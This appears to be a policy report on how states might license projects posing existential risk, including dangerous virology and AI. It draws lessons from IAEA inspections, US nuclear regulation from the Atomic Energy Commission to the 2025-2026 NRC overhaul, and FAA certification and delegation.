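Wilson suggests that when no amount of research can establish a risk's probability, the experts could order precautions based on the worst case, as long as these cost little and take no money from more urgent needs. For example, they might require a failsafe in any superintelligent AI that controls weapons, or stop scientists from synthesising certain deadly viruses until experts can show that a vaccine would prevent deaths on a global scale.

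Wilson's model is the United States Environmental Protection Agency, which makes and enforces rules under statutes passed by Congress. His experts could have many of the same tools, including permits, reporting duties, impact statements, laboratory safety rules, bans and penalties for violators. The submission duty requires only permits and reporting duties, and both the virology laboratory and the AI developer would come under the treaty from the start. The comparison is weaker on enforcement, because the American agency can take a company to court in its own country, while an international body has no police or courts of its own and would depend on each member state to pass its rules into law and punish people who break them. Wilson expects that states will want to keep some decisions for themselves.

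### A board that vets research projects

In *Catastrophe* (2004), Richard Posner suggested that technologically advanced countries each pass a law requiring certain scientific projects to go before a catastrophic-risk assessment board. In the United States, this would be a federal board that automatically reviewed individual projects planned in listed fields, such as nanotechnology and high-energy physics, and could forbid any that posed an undue risk to human survival. Each country would have to settle in its law who appoints the members.

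*The Big One* (Parson 2007), a long review of Posner's book, helps show where such a board would work. Posner concentrated on four dangers: asteroids, a particle accelerator accident, climate change and bioterrorism. Reviewing research projects does not help against asteroids and helps little against climate change. It suits accelerators best, because they are so large and expensive that governments already control them. Biology is harder because, as Parson points out, the relevant skills and equipment are cheap, widespread and closely tied to useful work, which makes the knowledge nearly impossible to control. He adds that decisions about bioterrorism need a process that is both trusted and secret, almost the opposite of the open office that Boyd and Wilson want.

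The members would also need to know what makes a risk undue. Posner's method was cost-benefit analysis, with bold guesses where there were no data. Parson thinks this gives very limited help, because it suggests that society should do more about each danger but not how much more, or more of what. On accelerators, he thinks the real choice is how much risk a society will accept for the sake of knowledge, and that putting a price on the material benefits of physics misses most of what matters in that choice.

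The board could administer the submission duty in its listed fields without much difficulty. A legislature could add virology and AI to the list, but it would have to do so before a dangerous project arose.

### An agency that every dangerous project must notify

The submission duty comes from Arvidsson, whose procedures for notifying, authorising and registering projects are taken mostly from Kohler's draft law. A review would therefore start when an applicant submits a project or, under Kohler's draft, when someone sends an anonymous tip. The agency would carry out the reliability review before approving a project, and a project that failed the review would have to wait.

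He imagines an international agency staffed by scientists, lawyers, scholars of existential risk and representatives of national governments, but deliberately leaves its design to others. His thesis does not cover who would appoint the head, how large the staff would be or how an applicant could appeal. He sees little value in using the review for nuclear war or natural hazards, so the agency would cover less than its name might suggest.

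The submission duty would also be hard to apply to secret state projects, such as one of Arvidsson's examples, the first nuclear test in July 1945. In a secret Manhattan Project report, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller found it very unlikely that such an explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but called further work "highly desirable". The surviving text dates from 1946, so a reviewer in 1945 would have had to work from the calculations behind it. Arvidsson thinks a reviewer could reasonably have delayed the test, since Germany had already surrendered and nobody outside the project had checked the argument. He admits that this is theoretical, because the whole project was secret. A government that is hiding a weapons programme from its enemies is unlikely to enter it in a database, so the duty would cover state projects only when the state was willing to submit them.

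The four proposals compare as follows.

| | New Zealand commissioner | Treaty body of experts | Posner's board | Arvidsson's agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Find and rank risks, advise | Set rules for technologies | Vet projects in listed fields | Check and authorise dangerous projects |
| Strongest power | Publish a report | Require states to ban a technology | Forbid a project | Hold a project up, perhaps for decades |
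| Place in government | Office of Parliament | Outside any one government, under a treaty | National, probably federal in the United States | International, under a treaty |
| Who appoints it | Governor-General on Parliament's advice, if it follows its model | Open, with seats balanced by expertise and region | Left to each country's law | Open |
| What starts a review | Its own decision or a reporting date | Data that give reasonable grounds for concern | A project in a listed field | The applicant's notification |
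| Could it run the submission duty? | No | Yes, through member states | Yes, in listed fields | Yes, by design |

### Dangers that start abroad

Posner's board and the New Zealand commissioner are national bodies, but an existential catastrophe could begin in any country. A national agency can compel people on its own territory and attach conditions to public money spent abroad, as the United States could have done with its contribution to the Large Hadron Collider. It cannot inspect a foreign laboratory without permission.

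Strict rules at home may push a project to another country. Wilson recalls Richard Seed, an American physicist who wanted to be the first to clone a human being and threatened to do it in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned it. Wilson fears that if only some countries regulate, the others will have a monopoly on dangerous technologies. Governments that expect this may choose not to regulate, and countries may cut back on safety to get ahead. The danger is greater for work that a few people can do with cheap equipment than for a particle collider, which can't be moved.

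Boyd and Wilson had to answer this objection because New Zealand is small and could do little to stop a catastrophe abroad. They reply that every global catastrophe starts somewhere and grows by some mechanism, that an existential one must also affect every last person, and that a country can intervene at any of these points. New Zealand could prevent the catastrophes that might plausibly start there, such as biological or agricultural ones, and prepare to withstand those that start elsewhere. As a remote island country that might do better than most in a severe pandemic or a nuclear winter, it could also try to ensure that somebody survives. They recommend joint projects with Australia, research on worst cases that other countries could use, and raising foreign aid to 0.7 per cent of national income to make neighbouring countries more resilient.

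These plans are sensible, but they need stockpiles, research grants and diplomats, and hardly any of them involve regulation. A national agency with strong licensing powers would need quite different tools against foreign dangers, and existing ministries already have most of those tools. Larger countries have somewhat more leverage, because foreign companies must accept their safety rules to sell in their markets. This leverage does not extend to a foreign government's own laboratory or a developer with nothing to sell.

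Arvidsson prefers an international agency mainly because the risks cross borders. He also thinks that an agency can be designed more flexibly than a court, and that its staff could draw on existing research about existential risk. He calls this a preliminary view and lists many obstacles. States may lack the political will to create the agency or be unwilling to give up sovereignty to it. It would need money and some way to monitor projects and enforce its decisions. Nobody has settled what its jurisdiction, powers or structure should be. He quotes Toby Ord, who finds it unclear whether international institutions for existential risk should advise or regulate, and whether they should be small new agencies or major changes to bodies like the UN Security Council.

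Posner proposed a national board covering several hazards and two international agencies with one field each, environmental protection and bioweaponry. Parson welcomed his call for powerful new organisations to enforce environmental agreements and coordinate investigations of bioterrorism. Hughes, in *Global Technology Regulation*, compared genetic, molecular and information technologies with nuclear and biological weapons, then proposed a single global regime for all three technologies.

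### What an international inspectorate can do

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, is the obvious precedent. It deals with one hazard, but its record shows how much power states will give to outsiders. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, member states without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material to the agency. Its inspectors check the declarations by counting and weighing items, taking samples, reading seals and reviewing surveillance camera images. This arrangement is similar to the submission duty, except that a state rather than a laboratory makes the declaration.

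If inspectors find that nuclear material is missing, or a state refuses to let them check, the 35-government board of the International Atomic Energy Agency can report the state to the UN Security Council. The agency cannot close a reactor, seize plutonium or fine anybody. It also leaves nuclear safety largely to its members. It publishes standards and sends experts to review a country's arrangements when asked, but national regulators license reactors. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept inspections only at sites they have volunteered.

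The agency's experience in Iraq and North Korea shows both its value and its limits. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were regularly visiting its declared sites, and its full extent became known only after the 1991 Gulf War. In response, the agency drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, but signing it is voluntary. Inspectors did better in North Korea, where samples they took in 1992 did not match the government's account of its plutonium. When North Korea refused them access to two more sites, the agency's board reported it to the Security Council. Ten years later North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the treaty, and in 2006 it tested a bomb. The agency had noticed the problem about thirteen years earlier but had no means of preventing the test.

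An international agency for existential risk would probably have a harder job than the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors look for material that is difficult to make and can be weighed. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as the amount from which somebody might be able to build a bomb, so its inspectors know roughly how large a discrepancy they must be able to detect. But a virologist can grow a dangerous virus from a sample too small to weigh, and copying an AI model leaves the original in place. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor what people do, which is more intrusive than counting what they have and would give governments more reason to refuse.

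States seem unlikely to give an international agency for existential risk stronger powers over biology and computing than they have given the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) over nuclear weapons. A more realistic arrangement would copy the IAEA's division of labour. National agencies would receive the risk assessments and order any halts, and international inspectors would check their work.

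### Options at the United Nations

A new organisation may not be necessary. Wilson considered placing his treaty under the United Nations, which has money and political weight, or under the World Health Organization (WHO), which already works on laboratory safety. He noted that the WHO had produced only one treaty, the 2003 convention on tobacco. Its members have since adopted a second, the Pandemic Agreement of May 2025. He advised against extending existing treaties to cover the new technologies, because states had written them for other purposes and would have to change them radically. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2013) likewise thought that an engineered virus or AI seemed to fall outside the mandate of the UN Environment Programme. It thought that the best option was perhaps a new international body to explore the benefits, risks and ethics of emerging technologies.

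Arvidsson summarises several options for the United Nations that Boyd and Wilson set out in their earlier 2020 article. Member states could make sure that some UN body deals directly with each hazard, such as AI or biotechnology. They could also create an overarching body that treats existential risk as a separate category and recommends which risks deserve more or fewer resources immediately. Finally, the United Nations could work to protect future generations. The first option keeps the expertise for each hazard together but leaves nobody to compare the hazards. The second is similar to the New Zealand commissioner, but on a global scale.

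The UN Secretary-General's report *Our Common Agenda* (2021) proposed a Futures Laboratory that would help with reports on catastrophic risks. It also listed proposals from governments and campaigners for a UN commissioner for future generations, a commission of "global guardians", or a new role for the Trusteeship Council, which used to supervise colonies on their way to independence. Arvidsson takes these ideas as a sign that the United Nations might one day accept responsibility for existential risk. However, according to *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, only a handful of studies have looked at whether the United Nations or existing international law is fit to handle such risks.

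None of these UN bodies could license or stop a project. An overarching body could advise governments to spend more on reducing the risk from engineered pathogens and less on the risk from asteroids, but a laboratory would still send its risk assessment to an agency in its own country, if there was one.

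## What does nuclear regulation show about licensing rare disasters?

Since the 1950s, anyone who wants to build a civilian nuclear reactor in the United States has had to give a federal agency a safety analysis and wait for permission. Arvidsson would impose a similar submission duty on every dangerous project. A reactor accident could not wipe out humanity, but here too officials cannot wait for a run of disasters to learn which designs are safe. The American regulator has worked on this problem for decades, and critics have accused it both of crippling the nuclear industry and of serving the industry's interests.

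### Why Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission

A 1954 law gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) three jobs: developing nuclear weapons, promoting private nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. Walker (2000) describes these jobs in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946* as in many respects incompatible, especially within a single agency. The commissioners feared losing a "nuclear power race" to the Soviet Union, and one said in 1955 that the great hazard was unnecessary regulation.

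In January 1956, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a design that engineers understood much less well than ordinary reactors, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Atomic Energy Commission's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported internally that there was too little information to be sure the public would be safe. The commissioners granted a construction permit anyway. In 1966 some of the reactor's fuel melted, but nobody outside the plant was harmed.

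The AEC's reputation got worse in the early 1970s. After small-scale tests of emergency cooling systems failed, it issued interim safety criteria before its own task force had finished studying the problem. According to the NRC's official history, the hearings that followed took 135 days, filled more than 22,000 pages and revealed that the AEC's own experts disagreed. The AEC also announced plans to bury radioactive waste in a Kansas salt mine without a thorough geological survey, and had to give up the site. When critics complained that hot water from power plants was harming fish, it replied that its statute covered only radiation. The courts agreed, and Congress had to extend the law.

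In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission's narrow reading of the National Environmental Policy Act made "a mockery of the Act". Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider later invoked the same law without success. The 1971 judges had an easier task, because the law clearly applied to reactor licences and they did not have to decide whether reactors were safe.

Both sides eventually wanted to split the AEC. Opponents of nuclear power compared it to a fox guarding a henhouse, and after the 1973 oil embargo President Nixon hoped that a separate agency would license plants faster. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The following January, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation, and a research agency that later became part of the Department of Energy took over the AEC's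 other work. Promoters of nuclear power could no longer overrule the safety staff from within the same organisation, but the NRC inherited the AEC's unanswered safety questions.

### How the NRC licenses a reactor

Five commissioners run the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A license applicant submits a safety analysis covering the site, the design, possible accidents and how the plant would respond to them. NRC engineers check it, send back questions and write their own evaluation. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards has traditionally reviewed the application separately, and people with a legal stake in the outcome can ask for a hearing. The applicant therefore does most of the analysis, and the NRC looks for gaps and mistakes in it.

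Under the 1954 law, a company first obtained a construction permit and later a licence to load fuel and operate. The permit required only "reasonable assurance" that the plant would be safe, so building could start while some safety questions remained open. AEC officials knew that this was debatable, but thought they had no alternative because the technology was so young. In the late 1980s the NRC created a single combined licence to spare companies a second round of licensing, so it had to decide how complete a design must be before construction starts. It chose to ask for more detail about the parts that matter most to safety.

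After the plant opens, the NRC stations at least two resident inspectors there. The first licence lasts 40 years, and the NRC can extend it by up to 20 years at a time. Congress based the 40-year period on the time utilities took to pay off coal and oil plants. Companies pay for nearly all of this regulation. Applicants have recently paid a little over $300 per hour of staff time, and owners pay about $5 million a year in fees for each operating reactor.

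Charging applicants by the hour for reviews saves taxpayers money, but it makes an unfamiliar design more expensive to license than a familiar one, because the staff have more questions about it. An agency funded by fees also depends on the industry it regulates, so an agency for existential risk that did its job by stopping projects would soon lose its funding.

### Estimating the chance of a rare accident

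For its first decades the NRC relied mostly on engineering judgement. Its experts imagined accidents they found credible and required several independent layers of protection against them, an approach called defence in depth. This protected the public well, but the NRC could not use it to work out which accidents mattered most, or when an extra safety system was worth its price.

Analysts use probabilistic risk assessment to try to answer these questions by calculation. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the first large study, which the AEC commissioned in 1972 and the NRC published in 1975. The analyst starts with something that might go wrong, such as a broken pipe, and works through the safety systems that would then have to function. This produces an event tree, which branches wherever a system can work or fail.

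In an example with invented figures, a small pipe breaks once in a thousand years of operation. Emergency cooling then fails one time in a hundred. When it does, the operators fail to start the backup soon enough one time in ten. If the core melts, the containment building around the reactor fails one time in twenty. Multiplying along each branch gives the following frequencies.

| What happens after the pipe breaks | Calculation | Frequency per year |
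|---|---|---|
| Emergency cooling works | 0.001 × 0.99 | 0.00099 |
| Cooling fails, backup works | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.9 | 0.000009 |
| Both fail, core melts, containment holds | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.95 | 0.00000095 |
| Both fail, core melts, containment fails | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.05 | 0.00000005 |

The core would melt about once in a million years, and a large release of radiation would follow about once in 20 million years. The analyst draws a similar tree for every other starting event and adds up the results, and the NRC can compare the totals with its numerical safety goals.

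Such a calculation can badly underestimate the risk if one cause disables two systems at once. In March 1975 a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment. If a fire or flood knocked out both the cooling and the backup in one of every 200 pipe breaks, the core in the example would melt about six times as often. An analyst who had not thought of a shared cause would have no reason to doubt the lower figure.

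The best data come from ordinary components such as pumps, valves and emergency generators, which operators test regularly, so analysts can count how often they fail. Analysts also use near misses, in which some protections failed and the rest held. Even so, an NRC comparison in the 1980s found that the true risk of a melted core might be ten times higher or lower than the estimate. The accident record gives a rough check. Accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed five reactor cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Assessments of American plants usually give a much lower risk, although the comparison is imperfect because Chernobyl had a very different design and the three Fukushima reactors failed together.

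A virology laboratory that wants to alter a virus could supply some of the same data, such as how often filters leak or workers infect themselves, but it could not count how often the altered virus had spread around the world, because that virus does not exist yet. An AI developer might know how often its security fails but have no failure rate for an ability that no earlier model had. Nobody could be confident that the list of starting events was complete in either case. An event tree for human extinction might therefore have well-measured probabilities for its early branches and guesses for its last ones, and multiplying them would give an estimate no better than the guesses.

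### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from a reactor. The instruments did not clearly show the operators what was happening, and the operators reduced the emergency cooling to a trickle when the reactor needed it. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and fewer than 20 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, out of about 66 million curies in the reactor. Two decades of studies found no increase in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident. But about 144,000 people left the area, partly because the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) feared for a time that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode.

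Before the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC and the industry had expected a serious reactor accident to start with a break in a large pipe, and had paid much less attention to small faults that operators might make worse. The Rasmussen study had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk. But critics had shown that its data did not support its reassuring comparisons with fires and plane crashes, and the NRC had withdrawn its full endorsement of the study's summary two months before the accident. The study was probably more useful for finding weak points than for calculating the total risk.

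In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there recognised the problem in time. Nobody made sure that the staff at Three Mile Island learned from this warning. After the accident there, the NRC set up an office to collect and study operating data from all plants. It also tightened the training and testing of operators, promoted the use of simulators, expanded its resident inspections and studied how small faults can grow.

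The NRC also required an evacuation plan for everyone within ten miles of a plant, but it could not make state governments take part. New York refused to cooperate over the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and the owner eventually agreed not to run it. Massachusetts refused over Seabrook, just across the border in New Hampshire. Under a rule it adopted in 1988, the NRC assumed that state officials would help in a real emergency whatever they said beforehand, and it licensed Seabrook on that basis. A national agency for several hazards could run into the same problem wherever its safety plans relied on local police or hospitals.

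### Who is to blame for stalled construction?

The owners of Yankee Rowe, an early nuclear plant in Massachusetts, applied for a construction permit in 1956 and had an operating licence by 1960. The 175-megawatt plant cost about $39 million. The owners of Seabrook, a later plant, applied in 1973 and didn't get a full licence until 1990. The 1,150-megawatt plant cost more than $6 billion, which was about 23 times as much per megawatt as Yankee Rowe, or roughly five times as much after adjusting for general inflation.

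Joe Dominguez, head of the largest American operator of nuclear plants, said in 2025 that regulatory delay was the industry's biggest problem. "We're wasting too much time on permitting and we're answering silly questions," he said, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. New designs are expensive to license. NuScale, a developer of small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million preparing its first design application. Detailed requirements can also raise costs long after a company gets its permit, as when the NRC ordered changes to half-built plants after Three Mile Island.

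Regulation can't fully explain the decline of American nuclear power. Utilities ordered their last reactors of that era in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident, when high interest rates and slower growth in electricity use had already made large plants a poor investment. In the 2000s the industry promised a revival. EIRP (2026), an American energy policy think tank, recounts that Congress increased the NRC's budget by two-thirds to handle the expected applications, but the revival did not come and the agency had to shrink again. Cheap natural gas then helped to close a dozen reactors that already had licences.

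Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) repeats a think tank's count that only two plants had won approval under the framework the NRC adopted in 1989. That seems to be a count of completed reactors rather than approvals. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC issued combined licences for fourteen reactors at eight sites, and companies finished only two of them, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Vogtle's owners waited about four years for their licence, then more than eleven for the first reactor, and the project cost around $35 billion in total. In South Carolina, the owners of two reactors of the same design abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. The problems at both sites were mainly an unfinished design, inexperienced suppliers and a contractor that went bankrupt. The NRC made nuclear power more expensive, but most companies it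 licensed in this period didn't use their licences.

### Too strict and too lenient

In 1994 a consulting firm working for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, called the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a "serious threat to America's nuclear energy resource". It complained of intrusive inspectors and of rules that specified how to make a plant safe instead of what result to achieve. Ivan Selin, the NRC's chairman, partly agreed, saying the agency might be imposing costs that the safety benefits did not justify. In 1998 a senator who controlled the agency's funding threatened to cut its budget by about a third. In 2000 the NRC introduced an oversight process that concentrates inspections on the equipment and plants that pose the greatest risks.

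A cautious regulator can still have good reasons for ignoring a reassuring calculation. In 1997 the commissioners voted to require a spray system inside the containment building of a new Westinghouse design, although the risk assessment indicated that the plant was safe enough without one. The company saw this as an unnecessary expense, but someone could reasonably see it as fairly cheap insurance, given that such assessments could be wrong by a factor of ten.

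Other critics accuse the NRC of capture, meaning that it is too close to the companies it oversees. Their best evidence is a second incident at Davis-Besse. In 2001 NRC staff suspected cracks in the top of the reactor and drafted an order to shut it down for inspection by the end of the year, but then let the owner run it until February 2002. After the shutdown, workers found that acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

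Both charges can be true of one agency. Officials may be strict with a new applicant because nobody yet depends on its unbuilt plant, and lenient with an existing operator because a shutdown would cost it a great deal of money every day. The same habit would be worrying in an agency for existential risk, because the agency would be strictest with small newcomers and most lenient with the largest laboratories and companies, which may be running the most dangerous projects.

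### Japan before and after Fukushima

Until 2012 Japan had an arrangement much like the one Congress abolished in 1974. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between the two kinds of work. In 2008 engineers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres might hit the Fukushima Daiichi plant, whose defences were built for a wave of less than 6 metres. The company did not strengthen the defences, and it told the regulator about the figure only on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami of about that height flooded the plant and cut off its power, and three reactors melted down.

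An independent commission appointed by the Japanese parliament called the Fukushima disaster man-made. It found that TEPCO, the plant's operator, had repeatedly persuaded regulators to postpone or weaken safety requirements, and that the regulators knew less than the company. In September 2012 Japan replaced its nuclear safety agency with a Nuclear Regulation Authority run by five commissioners. The new law attached the authority to the environment ministry and in principle barred its staff from returning to posts that promote nuclear power. From July 2013 every existing reactor had to meet new standards before it could restart.

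Japan had 54 reactors before the Fukushima accident, and operators had restarted 14 by the end of 2024. In November 2024 the new authority rejected a reactor for the first time under the new standards, because the owner of the Tsuruga plant could not rule out an active fault beneath it. The old agency would probably not have rejected it. But the law, the standards and public opinion had changed too, and courts and local governments also kept reactors closed, so neither the rejection nor the low number of restarts can be attributed to the new structure alone. Japan also reformed its regulator only after a catastrophe, whereas the United States separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation five years before its worst commercial accident. For existential risk, such reforms would be useful only if they came before the catastrophe.

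### The overhaul since 2024

Congress responded to complaints about slow licensing with the ADVANCE Act of 2024. The act reduced fees for developers of advanced reactors, offered prizes and gave the NRC new ways to recruit and keep staff. It also required the NRC to update its mission statement, and the January 2025 version recognises the agency's role in enabling nuclear technology (NRC 2026). This restored a little of the promotional purpose that the AEC had before it was broken up fifty years earlier.

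President Trump went further in Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, which criticised the NRC for trying to protect Americans from the most remote risks without proper regard for the cost. This criticism is a problem for anyone who wants an agency for existential risk, since that agency would deal mainly with remote risks. The NRC would have to decide on new reactors within 18 months and, according to its *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, finish rewriting all its rules within 18 months too.

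That second deadline fell on 23 November 2026. In March officials said they would meet it, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) shows that by September they had scheduled most of the major final rules for January to March 2027. These include the rules on radiation protection, very small reactors and reactor oversight. The White House now reviews NRC rules before publication, which takes 70 days on average (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026).

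The NRC had still changed a good deal by late November 2026:

- In March it finished a licensing route for reactors of any design, nearly two years before the deadline that Congress had set. It also issued its first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades, to TerraPower in Wyoming.
- Since May, applicants have been able to rely on general findings for 100 of 119 environmental issues, provided that their plant and site fit certain assumptions, as National Law Review's *NRC’s Generic Environmental Impact Statement Streamlines Environmental Review for New Nuclear Projects* (2026) explains.
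- In October it allowed applicants to reuse data from reactors that the Energy and Defense departments had tested. Critics feared that classified data would make independent checks harder, but the NRC insisted that it would still do its own review, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.
- In November it published time limits for hearings that opponents request. Most should finish in about a year and the simplest in about six months. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) reports that hearings will no longer wait for the staff to complete their technical review.

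The NRC also moved to narrow the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had doubted the Detroit breeder in 1956. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) describes a rule, due to take effect in February 2027 unless there are serious objections, under which the committee will concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The committee will still review the kind of case in which it was most useful, but it will lose its regular review of the NRC's safety research and its right to propose a new rule and get an answer within 90 days. Those powers allowed it to raise dangers that nobody had asked about. The NRC expects the whole change to save only about $390,000 a year.

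The NRC has meanwhile lost experienced people. Bradley Crowell, one of the commissioners, told Congress in May 2026 that interns and fellows would replace its most senior staff. The president also dismissed a commissioner in 2025, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank on nuclear security, argued that the president's orders had compromised the NRC's independence. Ho Nieh, the chairman, rejected that charge in an interview for *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (Murphy, 2026). He said that the NRC still makes its own decisions and would spend more than 18 months on a reactor if safety required it.

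It will take a long time to find out whether the changes make reactors more dangerous. Suppose each of about 95 American reactors has a one-in-10,000 chance of a core melt each year. The chance of at least one melt in the next ten years is then about 9 per cent. If the changes doubled the risk, that chance would rise to about 17 per cent, but a decade without a melt would still be the most likely outcome. Supporters of the changes could then take that decade as proof that the old rules were excessive. An agency for existential risk would be even more exposed to this argument, because the disasters it tries to prevent should be much rarer.

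### What an agency for several hazards could borrow

Some of the NRC's arrangements would suit virology laboratories and AI developers with little change. A legislature could place the agency outside any department that funds or promotes their work, require applicants to produce and pay for the safety analysis, and let an outside committee publish its doubts before a decision. Collecting reports of near misses might even work better across several hazards, since people misread alarms and ignore warnings in other fields too. The law would need to protect reporting and penalize failures to report, because companies have little reason to disclose their mistakes.

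Other arrangements depend on nuclear plants being few, hard to hide and similar in design. The United States has only about 55 sites with operating power reactors, so assigning two inspectors to each takes little more than a hundred people. A reactor takes years to build, and nobody can hide or move it, whereas an altered virus fits in a freezer and a developer can run an AI model on rented computers in several countries. Most American reactors also belong to two basic types that engineers have studied for decades. Even for other types of reactor, the NRC needed until 2026 to complete a licensing route that Congress had asked for in 2019. An agency for several hazards would have to write rules for fields that have much less in common than reactors do and may change faster.

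Defence in depth would probably transfer more easily than probabilistic risk assessment, because an official can require several independent protections without knowing exactly how likely each is to fail. At a laboratory these might include sealed cabinets, filtered air and a period of quarantine for exposed workers. But at Three Mile Island the last protection was a thick building that kept most of the radiation in after the operators and the cooling had failed. There is no obvious equivalent for a contagious virus that has already left the laboratory or an AI model that somebody has copied.

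## What does aviation regulation show about expertise and delegation?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve every airliner built in the United States. Manufacturers know far more about their aircraft than the FAA does, so for more than half a century it has let some of their employees check designs on its behalf. Airline travel became much safer over the same period, but in 2017 the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX with a software fault that contributed to two crashes. An agency for existential risk would probably depend on the staff of laboratories and AI companies in much the same way, and it would have far fewer accidents to learn from.

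### How the FAA approves an aircraft

A manufacturer first needs a type certificate, which covers the design. The company and the FAA agree on which rules apply, and the company shows through analysis, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets them. The worse the consequences of a failure, the rarer it must be. A failure that could destroy the aircraft must happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. How the company classifies a possible failure therefore affects how much evidence it has to produce.

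The FAA audits a company's quality system before granting it a production certificate, which covers the factory. The company can then build copies of the approved design and, as the FAA's *Production Certificates* explains, obtain an airworthiness certificate for each copy without further proof. An airworthiness certificate covers a single aircraft and certifies that it matches the design and is safe to fly.

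If an aircraft model later proves faulty, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to every owner to inspect the aircraft, repair it or fly it differently. The FAA can also ground the model. An agency for existential risk would need a similar power, though copies of an AI model are harder to trace than aircraft.

### A separate investigator

After a crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause, including any failures by the FAA, and recommends changes. Congress created the board in 1967 within the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA, and made it fully independent in 1975. Independence matters because investigators who had approved an aircraft, or who shared a boss with those who had, would be tempted to blame the pilots.

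The NTSB has been willing to criticise the FAA. In 2013 the batteries of two Boeing 787s caught fire, and the model was grounded for three and a half months. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020), the NTSB concluded after one of the fires that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the most severe effects of a battery fire, and that the FAA had not noticed the gap.

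The National Transportation Safety Board can recommend safety changes but cannot order them. The Department of Transportation must answer its recommendations within 90 days but may reject them. The board also investigates railway, ship, highway and pipeline accidents, although a different agency regulates each of those industries. Skill at reconstructing accidents apparently transfers between industries more easily than the knowledge needed to approve a design.

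Regulators also need to hear about mistakes that almost caused a crash. In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped after making the same mistake in the same place. United had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn those at other airlines. The FAA soon required airliners to carry an instrument that warns the crew when the ground is too close. It also set up a confidential reporting scheme, which NASA took over in 1976 because pilots did not trust an agency that could take away their licences.

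Pilots, air traffic controllers and others now send NASA roughly 100,000 safety reports a year. NASA's analysts remove the names and alert the FAA and the industry to hazards, and the FAA can then change a procedure, chart or rule. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days, which gives people a reason to admit mistakes that nobody else noticed.

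Flying has become very safe. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes both 737 MAX crashes. The Senate Commerce Committee reports that US deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95 per cent in the 20 years before 2018. The airlines' international trade association counted seven fatal accidents in about 40 million flights in 2024. The following year was worse, with a collision between an army helicopter and an airliner over Washington that killed 67 people and an Air India crash that killed 260.

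Regulation is only part of the reason for the long decline in crashes. Engines, navigation and weather forecasts also improved, and airlines have always known that crashes frighten customers away.

### Why the FAA delegates

Congress allows the FAA to delegate certification work to qualified people outside the government. Under a programme the FAA set up in 2005, a manufacturer can run a unit of its own employees who decide on the FAA's behalf whether designs and parts meet the rules.

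The FAA delegates certification work because designees know the product better than any official could and its own staff is limited. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign or regional aviation authorities, describes delegation as common practice among most of the world's regulators. Its members did not think extensive delegation was dangerous in itself, provided the regulator stayed closely involved. The FAA intended designees to handle well-understood or low-risk designs, while its own engineers kept the new and safety-critical ones. In many cases designees have done more than 90 per cent of the certification work.

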